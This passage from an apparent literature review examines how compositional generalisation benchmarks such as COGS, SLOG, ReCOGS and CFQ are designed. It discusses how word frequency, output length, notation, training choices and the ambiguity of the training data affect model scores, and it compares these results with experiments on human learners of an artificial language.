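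Kim and Linzen test networks with one training example of a word and with a hundred. People can learn a word from very few examples, and Kim and Linzen cite evidence that one can be enough, so a network that needs a hundred is less capable in a way that matters. But a researcher needs both versions of the training set to tell whether the problem is learning the word or combining it with others. Even the larger version does not match word frequencies. It has 39,500 examples, according to Weißenhorn and colleagues, and "hedgehog" occurs in about a quarter of 1 per cent of them.

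Matching frequencies would make less difference to the structural cases, because they use ordinary words and the training data contain plenty of prepositional phrases. Two of these cases have longer sentences in the test than in training, so their scores also depend on length. Yao and Koller point out that this is not a problem for modified subjects, where training and test sentences are equally long. The training data may still provide too little evidence that subjects can be modified.

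COGS also does not control for the choice of word, since each lexical case relies on one word that Kim and Linzen picked at random. The Transformer did far better at moving "cockroach" from object to subject than at moving "hedgehog" from subject to object, but this does not show that the first kind of move is easier, because the words also differ. Using several words in each case would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the direction.

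A designer could combine the designs by keeping "hedgehog" out of object position and letting it appear as a subject about as often as other nouns appear across all roles. The designer could still name the withheld combination, and it would still be absent from training, but the word would no longer be rare.

### SLOG and more structural cases

With only three structural cases, COGS cannot show which kinds of new structure are difficult. Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, extended it to 17 structural cases, of which 14 are new. The generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each case, and the training set has 32,755 examples. The cases fall into four groups:

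- Six cases test new depths of nesting. Training includes depths of up to two and a depth of four, and the test uses a depth of three and depths of five to twelve.
- Four cases put modified phrases in new roles. In training, phrases such as "the cat on the mat" and "the cat that froze" occur as direct objects or on their own, and in the test they are subjects or indirect objects.
- Two cases concern the indirect object, as in "Who did Noah give the cake to?" Training has questions and relative clauses (such as "that Liam liked") about subjects and direct objects only.
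- Five cases turn familiar kinds of statement into questions, such as "What did Emma say that the cat found?"

*SLOG* has become widely used, but later work does not always describe it correctly. Its training data contain both relative clauses and questions, although *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), which calls *SLOG* the current standard evaluation for structural generalisation, says that they contain neither. Without such examples, the test would be unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because a network cannot infer how to translate a relative clause from training data that contain none.

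Li and colleagues tested a Transformer trained from scratch, two pretrained models (T5 and the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA) and the AM-Parser. All four got more than 99 per cent of the in-distribution test set right. On the generalisation set, Li and colleagues accepted logical forms that differed from the reference only in the order of their parts or the numbering of their variables.

| Case | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
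|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases, depths 5 to 12 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100 |
| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 0 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Centre embedding, depths 5 to 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Subject with a prepositional phrase | 0 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |
| Subject with a relative clause | 0 | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 |
| Relative clause about an indirect object | 4.7 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
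| Question about something in an embedded clause | 4.9 | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0 |
| All 17 cases | 27.1 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 |

In centre embedding, each clause interrupts the one around it, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". The plain Transformer trained on depths of one, two and four but got none of the depth-three sentences right. Their length cannot explain this failure, because the training data included deeper sentences of the same kind.

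Output length and nesting depth both contribute to the errors. None of the Transformer-based models got any deeply nested sentence right if its output was longer than the longest in training. They also did badly on deeply nested sentences with shorter outputs, getting between 29 and 46 per cent right for prepositional phrases and none for centre embedding.

Even a named case can mix easy and difficult sentences. Li and colleagues broke down the results for prepositional phrases in new roles by construction:

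| Sentence | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 93.6 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9 | 50.5 | 75.5 | 100 |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5 | 9.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |

The first three sentences belong to the same case, in which the modified phrase is an indirect object, but the plain Transformer's scores on them range from 4.5 to 95.5 per cent. In the last two sentences, "the mat" or "a mat" comes between the verb and one of its nouns. The models tend to connect a verb with the nearest noun, so in "A cat on the mat froze" they often identify the mat as what froze. The label "modified indirect object" does not capture this difficulty.

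The AM-Parser failed completely on questions about embedded clauses for a different reason. It represents a sentence as a tree of links between words, and the version in these experiments cannot produce the crossing links that these questions require, so no amount of training would have helped. Another version, which allows crossing links, got 36 per cent of these questions right but did worse on most other cases.

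Unequal frequencies also affect SLOG. In the training outputs, a theme is 20 times as likely to be a numbered variable as the question mark that stands for "who" or "what". For "What did Emma sell to Liam?", the plain Transformer and LLaMA often wrote a variable instead of the question mark. The AM-Parser's scores on questions about direct and indirect objects ranged from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the random seed. Li and colleagues attribute this variation to how rarely the word meanings needed for these questions appear in training. Matching frequencies can matter for structural cases too, if the new structure depends on an output pattern that is rare in training.

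The results also depend on how the logical forms are written. In a shorter notation without variables, T5's overall score rose from 40.6 to 72.7 per cent, but it still got only 7.8 per cent of the deepest centre-embedded sentences right. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that further pretraining on rearranging sentence structures raised T5's score on such sentences by 8 or 14 points, depending on the version.

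*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) presents a network that learns all its rules for combining meanings from the data. In the original notation, it scored 67.3 per cent, close to the AM-Parser's score. Its standard deviation across ten runs was 0.2 points, compared with 4.3 points for the AM-Parser.

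## Keeping length, notation and training choices from deciding the score

Kim and Linzen (2020) concluded that higher accuracy on COGS would require networks with a stronger structural bias, or built-in preference for structured solutions, than Transformers and LSTMs have. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised an ordinary Transformer's score from 35 to 81 per cent on the same training and test sentences by changing only how they trained the network and a few details of its design. Much of the original failure therefore came from these choices rather than from the withheld combinations.

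### Stopping too early

The largest gain came from longer training. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, checking the network on held-out examples every 500 steps and ending training after five checks without improvement. When Csordás and colleagues turned this off in the original code and changed nothing else, the score rose to 65 per cent.

Early stopping failed here because the held-out examples came from the same distribution as the training data. The network soon got nearly all of them right, while its accuracy on the generalisation set was still climbing. In some experiments, early stopping would have selected a network with less than half the generalisation accuracy it reached by the end of training. The score also depended heavily on the random seed. Changing the seed in the original code from 1 to 2 gave a score of 2.5 per cent.

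The rest of the gain came from using a fixed learning rate, dropping a technique that discourages the network from being too certain, and changing the scale of the word embeddings relative to the position embeddings. Three ways of setting this scale scored 62, 78 and 80 per cent on the generalisation set. All three scored 100 per cent on the in-distribution examples, so nobody could have used those examples to choose between them.

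A Transformer can also represent the distance between two words instead of each word's position in the sentence. These relative positions added only about one point on COGS, but they made a large difference to length generalisation. SCAN's length split limits training commands to 22 actions, which removes some combinations from training altogether, and four fifths of the test commands contain these missing combinations. Raising the limit to 26 lets more of them into the training set, and relative positions then raised a Universal Transformer's accuracy from 21 to 100 per cent. With the original limit, they raised it only from 2 to 20 per cent, and Csordás and colleagues attribute the remaining failure to the missing combinations.

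Even with a held-out set that resembled the test, choosing the network with the lowest loss, as Kim and Linzen did, could have meant discarding the most accurate one. The loss is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to the correct output. On the generalisation set of COGS and on CFQ's MCD1 split, Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy rose together during training. On MCD1, they traced this to the questions the network never got right, on which it became increasingly confident in its wrong answers. The loss on these questions grew faster than it fell on the others.

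Better training did not help everywhere. On the MCD splits of CFQ, the average score rose only from 19 to 20 per cent. On COGS, Wu and colleagues list the improved Transformer at 95 per cent on the lexical cases and 0 on each of the three structural ones.

### Which data to tune on

Keysers and colleagues include a validation set with the same distribution as the test set in their MCD splits, but they advise against tuning on it and recommend a random split or part of the training data instead. A researcher might still prefer to tune on examples like those in the test, since in-distribution examples cannot show which settings help.

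Suppose a researcher tries fifty settings on the MCD1 validation set and keeps the best. The network has not trained on the withheld combinations, but the researcher has selected it for doing well on combinations of this kind. Its test score then shows that the architecture can be made to generalise in one known way, but not how well a model copes with combinations that nobody had in mind while developing it, which is what Keysers and colleagues want to measure.

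Wu and colleagues list one system with a COGS score of 88 per cent and note that its developers tuned it on data sampled from the generalisation set. The 81 per cent figure has some of the same problem, because Csordás and colleagues compared settings on the generalisation set and reported the best. Their 65 per cent figure is cleaner evidence, since it came from removing a single procedure.

Csordás and colleagues propose that future datasets include two generalisation sets, one for development and a harder one for the final test. Another solution is to fix all training choices in advance. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, which presents a parser for SLOG, used the same settings for all ten random seeds, trained the network for 50 rounds each time and reported the results of its last version.

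Even when the training settings are fixed, the choice of pretrained model can affect the score. The parser in that work reads the sentence with a pretrained network. Replacing this network with a newer and larger one raised the SLOG score from 75.9 to 90.7 per cent, with the data and other settings unchanged. The AM-Parser scored 70.8 per cent with the smaller network, so the fair comparison is with 75.9.

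### Symbols that carry no meaning

Wu and colleagues used the longer training in their 2023 experiments, so their Transformer scored 81.3 per cent on the original COGS. They then looked for obstacles in the logical forms. They trained every network from scratch with 20 random seeds.

In the COGS files, a variable such as x₃ consists of three separate symbols, "x", "_" and "3", and only the number distinguishes it from other variables. In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues deleted "x" and "_" from all the logical forms. The table gives the results for the three lexical cases they considered hardest, all of which involve names.

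| Case | Transformer, original | Transformer, without "x _" | LSTM, original | LSTM, without "x _" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name seen as subject, tested as object | 74.4 | 91.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Name seen alone, tested as object | 62.4 | 81.1 | 21.9 | 18.1 |
| Name seen alone, tested as subject | 97.6 | 99.2 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| Whole generalisation set | 81.3 | 83.6 | 32.1 | 34.9 |

Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is how often symbols follow each other. To translate "James rolled Paula", the network has to output a comma and then "Paula". But in the training outputs, a comma is followed by "x" 44,846 times and by "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. A network that has learned this pattern will tend to output a variable where it should output a name. Without the "x", this tendency is weaker because the variables begin with many different numbers.

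The LSTM's results fit this explanation less well. Its scores on two of the cases hardly changed or fell slightly. On names seen alone in training and tested as subjects, it reached 88.1 per cent when Wu and colleagues also removed the brackets, but only 65.4 per cent when they removed the commas too. These scores varied a lot between seeds, so the differences are uncertain.

Removing symbols made no significant difference to the structural cases.

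### Long outputs without deep nesting

In the two nesting cases, deeper sentences are also longer and require higher variable numbers. If the highest number in the training outputs is 47, the network's representation of 48 is still as random as when training began. A Transformer that learns a separate representation for each position has the same problem with late positions in a sentence.

In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables to match. For instance, joining "Mia ate a cake" to "The dog smiled" gives a longer input and higher variable numbers, but neither sentence becomes more deeply nested. They added between 256 and 3,072 of these examples to the 24,155 in the training set.

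Both the LSTM and the Transformer improved greatly on deeper nesting and overtook the best published results, which Wu and colleagues list as 25 per cent for nested clauses and 35 per cent for nested prepositional phrases. They conclude that the earlier failures were largely due to a lack of long training examples. The experiment supports this well, because the added examples contain no new depths of nesting. However, it does not separate the effect of output length from that of the unfamiliar numbers, since joining examples changes both.

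### Numbers tied to modifiers

Length cannot explain the failure on modified subjects, because the training and test sentences are equally long. But the variable numbers still differ, since modifiers in training occur only with fairly high numbers. In the training sentence "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is x₃ and the plate is x₆, because the object comes late. In the test sentence "The cake on the table burned", the cake is x₁ and the table is x₄.

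The clauses of the correct output are also in an order that never occurs in training. The logical form for a modified subject has the modifier as its first clause after the nouns with "the". Wu and colleagues found that none of the unmodified networks' outputs followed this order.

Their third experiment changed the training sentences in three ways:

- Preposing moves a modified object to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended". They did this in 5 per cent of the training examples with a prepositional phrase.
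- Filler words shift the numbers. They inserted "um" one to three times in 5 per cent of the training examples with a prepositional phrase, as in "The box in the tent Emma was um um lended".
- Participial phrases are a new kind of modifier, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". They added such phrases to subjects and objects in 15 per cent of the training examples.

In the COGS logical forms, the label "nmod" marks a prepositional phrase that modifies a noun. Wu and colleagues gave the participial phrases a new label, "acl", in one version of the test and used "nmod" in an easier version. The table gives the percentage of sentences with modified subjects that each network got right.

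| Training data | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With preposing | 18.6 | 8.1 |
| With preposing and filler words | 20.5 | 8.7 |
| With participial phrases, new label | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| With participial phrases, same label as prepositional phrases | 82.7 | 88.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that the numbering of variables was mostly responsible for the zeros. The preposed sentences support part of this claim. The fronted phrase is still an object, yet the Transformer's score rose from 0 to 18.6 per cent once modifiers occurred with low numbers. But this change does not affect notation alone, because the network also sees modified phrases at the beginning of a sentence for the first time.

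The results with participial phrases are harder to interpret. In "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", the modifier belongs to the subject. The sentence gives the network low numbers, but it also shows that subjects can have modifiers and that "froze" goes with "leaf", not with the nearer noun "spaceship". The original training data contain no such evidence, and the test was meant to measure how well the network handles these sentences without it.

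Comparing the two labels makes it possible to estimate how much the variable numbers contribute to the score. The participial sentences and their variable numbers are the same in both versions, so numbering cannot explain why the Transformer scored 24.7 per cent with one label and 82.7 per cent with the other. With the shared label, the training outputs already contain modified subjects in the form the test requires. The network only has to put a preposition where it has seen a participle, which is closer to lexical than to structural generalisation.

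Later error analysis also suggests that numbering was only part of the problem. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, retrained Wu and colleagues' Transformer on a revised dataset that includes preposing and filler words. The retrained Transformer got 19.7 per cent of the modified subjects right. Bruns examined its single-error outputs for sentences with one verb and the agent before the verb. The error was in the agent in 765 of 767 cases, and in 740 of those 765 the Transformer had chosen the noun closest to the verb.

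Bruns then added training sentences with a modified recipient, such as "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish". These also require the network to ignore a nearby noun, but the score on modified subjects was 22 per cent, not significantly higher. This result makes it more likely that the participial phrases worked because they modify subjects. Wu and colleagues themselves doubt that the original training data determine how a learner should treat a modified subject.

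### ReCOGS and semantic exact match

Wu and colleagues used these findings to build ReCOGS, a revised version of COGS. It includes the joined examples, the preposed objects and the filler words, but not the participial phrases. The logical forms have no "x _", and names receive variables as common nouns do. Verbs are separate from their roles, so that "eat.agent" becomes "eat" and "agent". For "Mia ate a cake", the two formats are:

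COGS: eat.agent(x₁, Mia) AND eat.theme(x₁, x₃) AND cake(x₃)

ReCOGS: Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6, 3) AND theme(6, 21)

The numbers in ReCOGS are random and unrelated to word positions. Each original example appears five times with different numbers. Together with the joined examples, this brings the training set to 135,547 examples.

Because the numbers are arbitrary, a network cannot be expected to guess the ones in the reference. Wu and colleagues therefore score outputs by semantic exact match. An output is correct if some one-to-one renaming of its variables turns it into the reference, whatever the order of the clauses. Here are three possible outputs for "Mia ate a cake":

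| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| cake(5); Mia(8); eat(2) AND theme(2, 5) AND agent(2, 8) | Correct: rename 8 as 3, 5 as 21 and 2 as 6 |
| Mia(8); cake(5); eat(2) AND agent(2, 5) AND theme(2, 8) | Wrong: the cake eats Mia |
| Mia(8); cake(8); eat(2) AND agent(2, 8) AND theme(2, 8) | Wrong: 8 would have to become both 3 and 21 |

Ordinary exact match would reject all three. The renaming test is enough to show that two COGS logical forms mean the same thing, because these forms only list statements joined by "and". Wu and colleagues note that a language with contradictions or statements of equality would need a more elaborate check.

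Networks still get nearly everything right on the ReCOGS in-distribution test set, and they no longer score zero on any case in the generalisation set. But their scores remain low where the structure is new. On modified subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4 per cent and the Transformer 4.5 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also made ReCOGS_pos, the version Bruns used, which keeps the numbers based on word positions. On it, the Transformer scored 88.6 per cent overall, 40.2 per cent on deeply nested prepositional phrases, 52.4 per cent on deeply nested clauses and the 19.7 per cent on modified subjects. Random numbers thus made modified subjects harder for the Transformer. Positional numbers were an obstacle when they were unfamiliar, but they also helped, because a network can find a noun's number from its place in the sentence. With random numbers, it has to remember which number it gave to which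 noun.

Wu and colleagues argue that no notation for meanings has a special status, so neither version is the correct one. One of their reviewers worried that this would encourage researchers to keep reformatting the data until scores rose. Wu and colleagues reply that rewriting a logical form does not compromise the test as long as the form's truth conditions stay the same. This is a good answer for changes to the outputs, but a weaker one for preposing and participial phrases, which change the sentences the network learns from.

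A high score on ReCOGS would not show that a network builds phrases out of smaller phrases, either. Bruns wrote a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. The program compares each sentence with 19 fixed patterns. When it looks for agents and themes, it ignores any noun that follows a preposition. It never combines a noun and its modifier into a larger unit, yet on ReCOGS_pos it got 100 per cent on both nesting cases and 92.2 per cent on modified subjects. Bruns supplied the possible parts of speech of every word, so the program's equally high scores on the lexical cases provide little evidence about learning.

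### Logical forms without variables

Another way to avoid arbitrary numbers is to do without variables. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, used such a format for COGS, and *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* still used it in 2024. "A girl in a house sneezed" becomes:

sneeze(agent = girl(nmod.in = house))

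Networks do much better with this kind of notation, as T5 did on SLOG. Wu and colleagues object that it does not always preserve the meaning. They give the example "A zebra needs to walk", which becomes:

need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra))

Read literally, this means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, without specifying that they are the same animal. If one zebra needed another to walk, and no zebra itself needed to walk, the logical form would be true but the sentence would be false. The format could not represent "A zebra saw itself" for the same reason. Wu and colleagues regard the high scores on this version as partly illusory, because the network no longer has to track which mentions refer to the same individual.

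The objection applies only to sentences in which one individual has several roles. The girl in the house has only one role, so the two notations are equivalent for her. A researcher testing nesting or modified subjects could therefore defend the simpler format, but should not compare its scores with those from the original.

### Rewriting the queries in CFQ

The format of the output also affects scores on CFQ, even though the designers matched the atoms of its MCD splits closely. SPARQL often repeats what English expresses once. Furrer and colleagues give the example "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", whose query needs four conditions:

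M0 directed M2 . M1 directed M2 . M0 directed M3 . M1 directed M3

T5 was trained to write {M0, M1} directed {M2, M3} instead of the full query, and a program expanded this shorter form into the full query. The gain was only 1.2 points.

Herzig, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations*, got a much larger improvement from a similar idea. They grouped conditions with the same subject and relation, shortened the names of relations and put brackets around each condition. "Married M2 and M3" becomes the single condition (?x0 spouses (M2, M3)). A program can reverse all these changes, so the rewritten query contains the same information. T5-base's average score on the three MCD splits rose from 34.6 to 60.8 per cent.

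In a second step, a program replaces every name and variable in the predicted query with the word "var", and a second T5 reads the question together with this outline and writes the query again. This raised the average to 67.8 per cent. With a three-billion-parameter T5, the two steps together raised the average from 49.5 to 83.8 per cent.

The split did not change, and neither did its compound divergence, which Keysers and colleagues compute from the generator's rules rather than the text of the queries. But the training and test outputs had become more similar to each other. Herzig and colleagues measured this on the validation sets by undoing one change at a time. A new structure is a query pattern that does not occur in training once names and variables are ignored. Length is counted in word pieces, the units of T5's input and output.

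| Query format | Accuracy | New structures | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SPARQL | 34.2% | 91.7% | 161 |
| All three changes | 60.8% | 80.9% | 104 |
| Without shorter names | 58.2% | 80.9% | 128 |
| Without brackets | 57.2% | 80.9% | 96 |
| Without grouping | 38.7% | 91.7% | 147 |

Grouping accounts for most of the gain and is the only change that reduces the share of new structures. Length seems to matter less, since the version without brackets has the shortest queries but not the highest accuracy. Much of T5's difficulty with the MCD splits therefore came from having to write out combinations in SPARQL. The higher score is a real improvement for someone who wants a working parser, but it is not directly comparable with the old one as a measure of composition, because fewer test outputs have an unfamiliar structure.

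The effect depends on pretraining. The new formats raised the average on CFQ from 28.0 to 47.9 per cent for a pretrained small T5, but only from 20.8 to 22.6 per cent for the same model without pretraining. They made little difference to accuracy on random splits, so an in-distribution test would not have shown that notation mattered.

Herzig and colleagues also put brackets into SCAN's action sequences to mark which actions belong together. With the brackets, T5's score rose from 15.2 to 100 per cent on SCAN's MCD1 split and from 14.5 to 54.7 per cent on the length split. However, they used a grammar of the commands to place the brackets, so the training outputs show the structure of each command, which a network trained on ordinary SCAN has to learn without the brackets.

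They tuned only the learning rate, choosing among three values. For SCAN, they tuned it on a different split from the ones they tested. For CFQ, they tuned it on the validation sets of the MCD splits. Keysers and colleagues advise against this, but a choice among three values leaves little room to overfit to the test set.

### When the wrong answers are too easy

A designer can avoid the problems of long outputs by asking for a yes or no answer. Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021) adapted CFQ in this way in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations*. The network receives a question and a query and has to decide whether they mean the same thing. Each question appears once with its correct query and three times with a wrong one.

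The difficulty of this task depends on where the wrong queries come from. Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues first took them at random from other questions. For "Which male person directed M2, M3, and M4", one such query begins with the code for a yes/no question and is about an actor who edited M1. A network can reject it without working out how the parts of the question fit together.

They also collected wrong queries from networks that they had trained to translate CFQ questions. One of these differs from the correct query only in its gender code, so a network has to compare the details of the question and the query to reject it. They used separate sources for the wrong queries in training and evaluation, so that combinations withheld from training could not leak into the training data through these queries.

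The table gives results on an MCD split as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network rates a matching pair higher than a non-matching one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Network | Random wrong queries | Wrong queries from trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.992 | 0.831 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1.000 | 0.879 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 0.999 | 0.874 |

With random wrong queries, the networks were almost perfect on a split designed to make the compounds in training and test very different. The questions were as new as in the harder version, but the task no longer required the networks to compose them. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, all three networks scored above 0.99 in both versions.

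Reporting accuracy would have hidden much of the difference. The LSTM's accuracy on the harder version was 82 per cent, but a network that always answers "no" would score about 75 per cent, because "no" is the correct answer to three of every four queries.

To check whether the harder version depends on structure, Kim and colleagues gave a Transformer the parse trees of the question and the query. They let it connect only words linked in the trees and names that occur in both texts. This raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.966, even though the restriction mainly removed connections available to the network.

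## Checking that the training data determine the expected answer

Even if a designer matches word frequencies, output lengths and notation, the training data may still allow two answers to a test question. In COGS, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training. A learner could conclude that these phrases can modify any noun or that they can modify only objects. Both rules fit every training example, but the test counts only the first as correct. Geiger and colleagues introduced their fairness requirement to exclude such cases, and they defined it precisely.

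### A learner that only looks things up

They describe a task as a tree. The leaves hold the parts of the input, and each higher node applies a function to the values below it. Their baseline learner is given the shape of the tree and, during training, the correct value at every node. It stores what each function returned for each input, and gives no answer for inputs it has not stored. A training set is fair if this learner then gets the whole task right.

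Their smallest example concerns logical statements. T ⇒ F ("if true, then false") is false, and the other three combinations of T and F are true. The second value also carries a sign: ¬ reverses it and ε leaves it as it is. This makes eight statements, which they divide as follows:

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ εT |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ εF |

To evaluate T ⇒ ¬T, the learner first looks up ¬T, which it stored as F from the third training statement. It then looks up T ⇒ F, which it stored as false from the first. The learner can therefore evaluate this new statement using only values stored during training. Without F ⇒ ¬T, the training data would show only that ¬ turns F into T, and ¬ might turn T into T as well.

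Geiger and colleagues built a much larger fair task, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The lookup learner solved this task perfectly. An LSTM got 98 per cent of the training examples right but only 53 per cent of the test examples, where guessing would get 33 per cent. Three other standard networks scored between 47 and 54 per cent on the test, and a network built to follow the task's tree reached 90 per cent. Because the training data were sufficient, a gap in the data cannot explain the standard networks' failure.

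The condition is very strict outside logic. In logic, a small training set can cover all of a function's inputs, because the only truth values are T and F. In SCAN's "jump" split, however, the action JUMP occurs in training only as the output for the command "jump" on its own, so the lookup learner has no entry for "twice" applied to JUMP. Taken literally, the condition would make this split unfair, along with most tests that put a known word in a new position. Moisio and colleagues read it more loosely, allowing a function to receive a new argument in the test if the argument has the same form as those it received in training. On this reading, "The baby liked the hedgehog" is a fair question, but all three structural cases in COGS are unfair.

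### "Sleepy" and "asleep"

*Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity with English adjectives. Most adjectives that can follow "is", as in "The cat is sleepy", can also precede a noun, as in "the sleepy cat", but "the asleep cat" is ungrammatical. If an adjective appears only after "is" in the training set, it may behave like either "sleepy" or "asleep". Testing the adjective before a noun presupposes that it behaves like "sleepy".

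People learn such restrictions although nobody lists the forbidden phrases for them. Perek and Goldberg (2018) give "an asleep boy" as one example in asking when speakers stop generalising. Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, distinguishes three reasons why a learner might never hear an expression: the language forbids it, nobody had occasion to say it, or speakers preferred another wording. If the language allows an expression and it occurs in a known share θ of observations, the probability of not seeing it in n observations is (1 − θ)ⁿ. If θ is 5 per cent, this probability is 36 per cent after 20 observations and 0.6 per cent after 100. An expression's absence is therefore weak evidence of a rule unless the sample is large.

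None of the thousands of subjects in the COGS training set contains a prepositional phrase. A learner that treated the training sentences as a random sample of the language would have good reason to infer that subjects cannot contain one, and this is true of the grammar that generated the training data. For such a learner, a larger training set from the same grammar would make the expected answer less plausible.

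### An easy case and a hard one

Jabbar and colleagues compare an easy and a hard case from COGS. In the easy case, a name such as "Paula" appears in training only on its own, paired with its meaning, and the test uses it as a subject or object. The hard case tests modified subjects. A Transformer trained from scratch got 98 per cent of the easy case right and none of the hard case. On ReCOGS, the revised version of the dataset, it scored 92 per cent on the easy case and 1 per cent on the hard case.

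They argue that "Paula" requires only two steps. The network can classify "Paula" as a name because its logical form has the same format as those of other names, and then treat it like those names, which occur as both subjects and objects. The second step is missing for modified subjects because no prepositional phrase occurs in a subject during training. Jabbar and colleagues tested this explanation on ReCOGS by removing each step from the "Paula" case and supplying the missing step for modified subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs.

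| Change to the training data | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paula" has a logical form like a verb's | "Paula" as subject | 92 | 3 |
| | "Paula" as object | 81 | 19 |
| No name occurs as a subject | "Paula" as subject | 92 | 22 |
| | "Paula" as object | 81 | 40 |
| No name occurs as an object | "Paula" as subject | 92 | 85 |
| | "Paula" as object | 81 | 62 |
| Phrases with "beside" also modify subjects | Modified subjects | 4 | 87 |

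The first change affects only the entry for "Paula", whose logical form now resembles that of an intransitive verb such as "smile". The collapse shows how much the network relied on the format. But the new entry hides the fact that "Paula" is a name and is also evidence that the word belongs to a different class, so even an ideal learner might hesitate to use it as a name.

Removing names from subject position also shrinks the training set, so Jabbar and colleagues trained for 80 passes through the data instead of 40. As a control, they removed names from object position instead. This barely affected performance on sentences with "Paula" as the subject, so the drop to 22 per cent was not simply due to having less data.

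One result fits their account less well. When no name occurred as an object in the training data, the network still got 62 per cent of the objects right, a higher score than when the training data lacked names as subjects. Jabbar and colleagues have no explanation for this. Common nouns may have helped, since in ReCOGS they have the same format as names and occur in both roles, but they did not help as much with subjects. Still, the result shows that a gap covering a whole class of words does not always prevent generalisation.

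In the last experiment, "in" and "on" still modified only objects in training, yet the score on modified subjects rose to 87 per cent. If the three prepositions are about equally common in the test, the sentences with "beside" cannot account for this alone. The network had learned from "beside" that the other two can also modify subjects. This result shows what the original training data lacked, but the change to the data, like the shared label in Wu and colleagues' experiment, also turns the case into lexical generalisation.

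Part of the difficulty comes from the sentences themselves, independently of their logical forms. Jabbar and colleagues trained a small language model on the ReCOGS sentences alone and measured its surprisal, which is higher for words to which the model assigns lower probability. Surprisal averaged 0.89 for a preposition after an object and 5.35 for one after a subject. This conflicts with earlier work by Yao and Koller, who concluded from a network's internal representations that its encoder learns the withheld structure but its decoder fails to use it.

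Jabbar and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained T5 on ReCOGS, and it got 76 per cent of the modified subjects right. They suggest that T5's pretraining had already included such subjects in ordinary English. This exposure cannot be sufficient, however, because T5 got under 1 per cent right on the same construction in SLOG, which uses a different training set and notation.

### What people do with the same gap

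In *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, Kim and Smolensky (2024) defend tests whose training data fit several possible rules. They argue that such tests are meant to be ambiguous, because the ambiguity reveals which rule a learner prefers. If people prefer the general rule, it is fair to expect the same of a model that should generalise as people do. Nobody had checked whether people prefer it after seeing modifiers in only one position, so Kim and Smolensky ran two experiments.

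The participants, adult English speakers, watched short videos of moving shapes and typed descriptions in an invented language. The language had five nouns, two verbs and one adjective. Its word order was verb, subject, object, with the adjective attached to the end of a noun. In the 20 training scenes, the adjective appeared only on the object. Four of the 14 test scenes required it on the subject.

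In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". Participants could have found the expected answer by copying English, which lets "blue" modify any noun. In the second experiment, the adjective therefore meant that a shape had cracked from the collision in the video. English has a construction for such results, as in "The man wiped the table clean", but the result can apply only to the object. "The man wiped the table exhausted" cannot mean that the wiping exhausted the man.

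| | "Blue" | "Cracked as a result" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 68 | 112 |
| Participants who learned the language | 26 | 55 |
| Expected answers, familiar structure | 98% | 94% |
| Expected answers, new structure | 88% | 68% |

Of the 55 successful learners in the second experiment, 27 put the adjective on the subject whenever the scene called for it, and another 21 did so at least once but not always. Only seven consistently left it out, as the narrow rule requires.

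These figures exclude participants who could not reproduce the training scenes perfectly, more than half in each experiment. Kim and Smolensky also tested adjectives, although COGS withholds prepositional phrases. In pilot studies with prepositional phrases, only 10 per cent of participants learned the language.

Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults in such an experiment have years of language experience and can pick up patterns from a few examples. A network trained from scratch on COGS has neither advantage. They also doubt that the second experiment prevented participants from relying on English. A participant who attached the adjective to the circle may have meant "The broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. When Kim and Smolensky asked what the word meant, many participants answered "broken" or "break". Kim and Smolensky warn that one cannot infer from such answers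 what structure a participant had in mind, so the answers do not settle whether participants relied on English.

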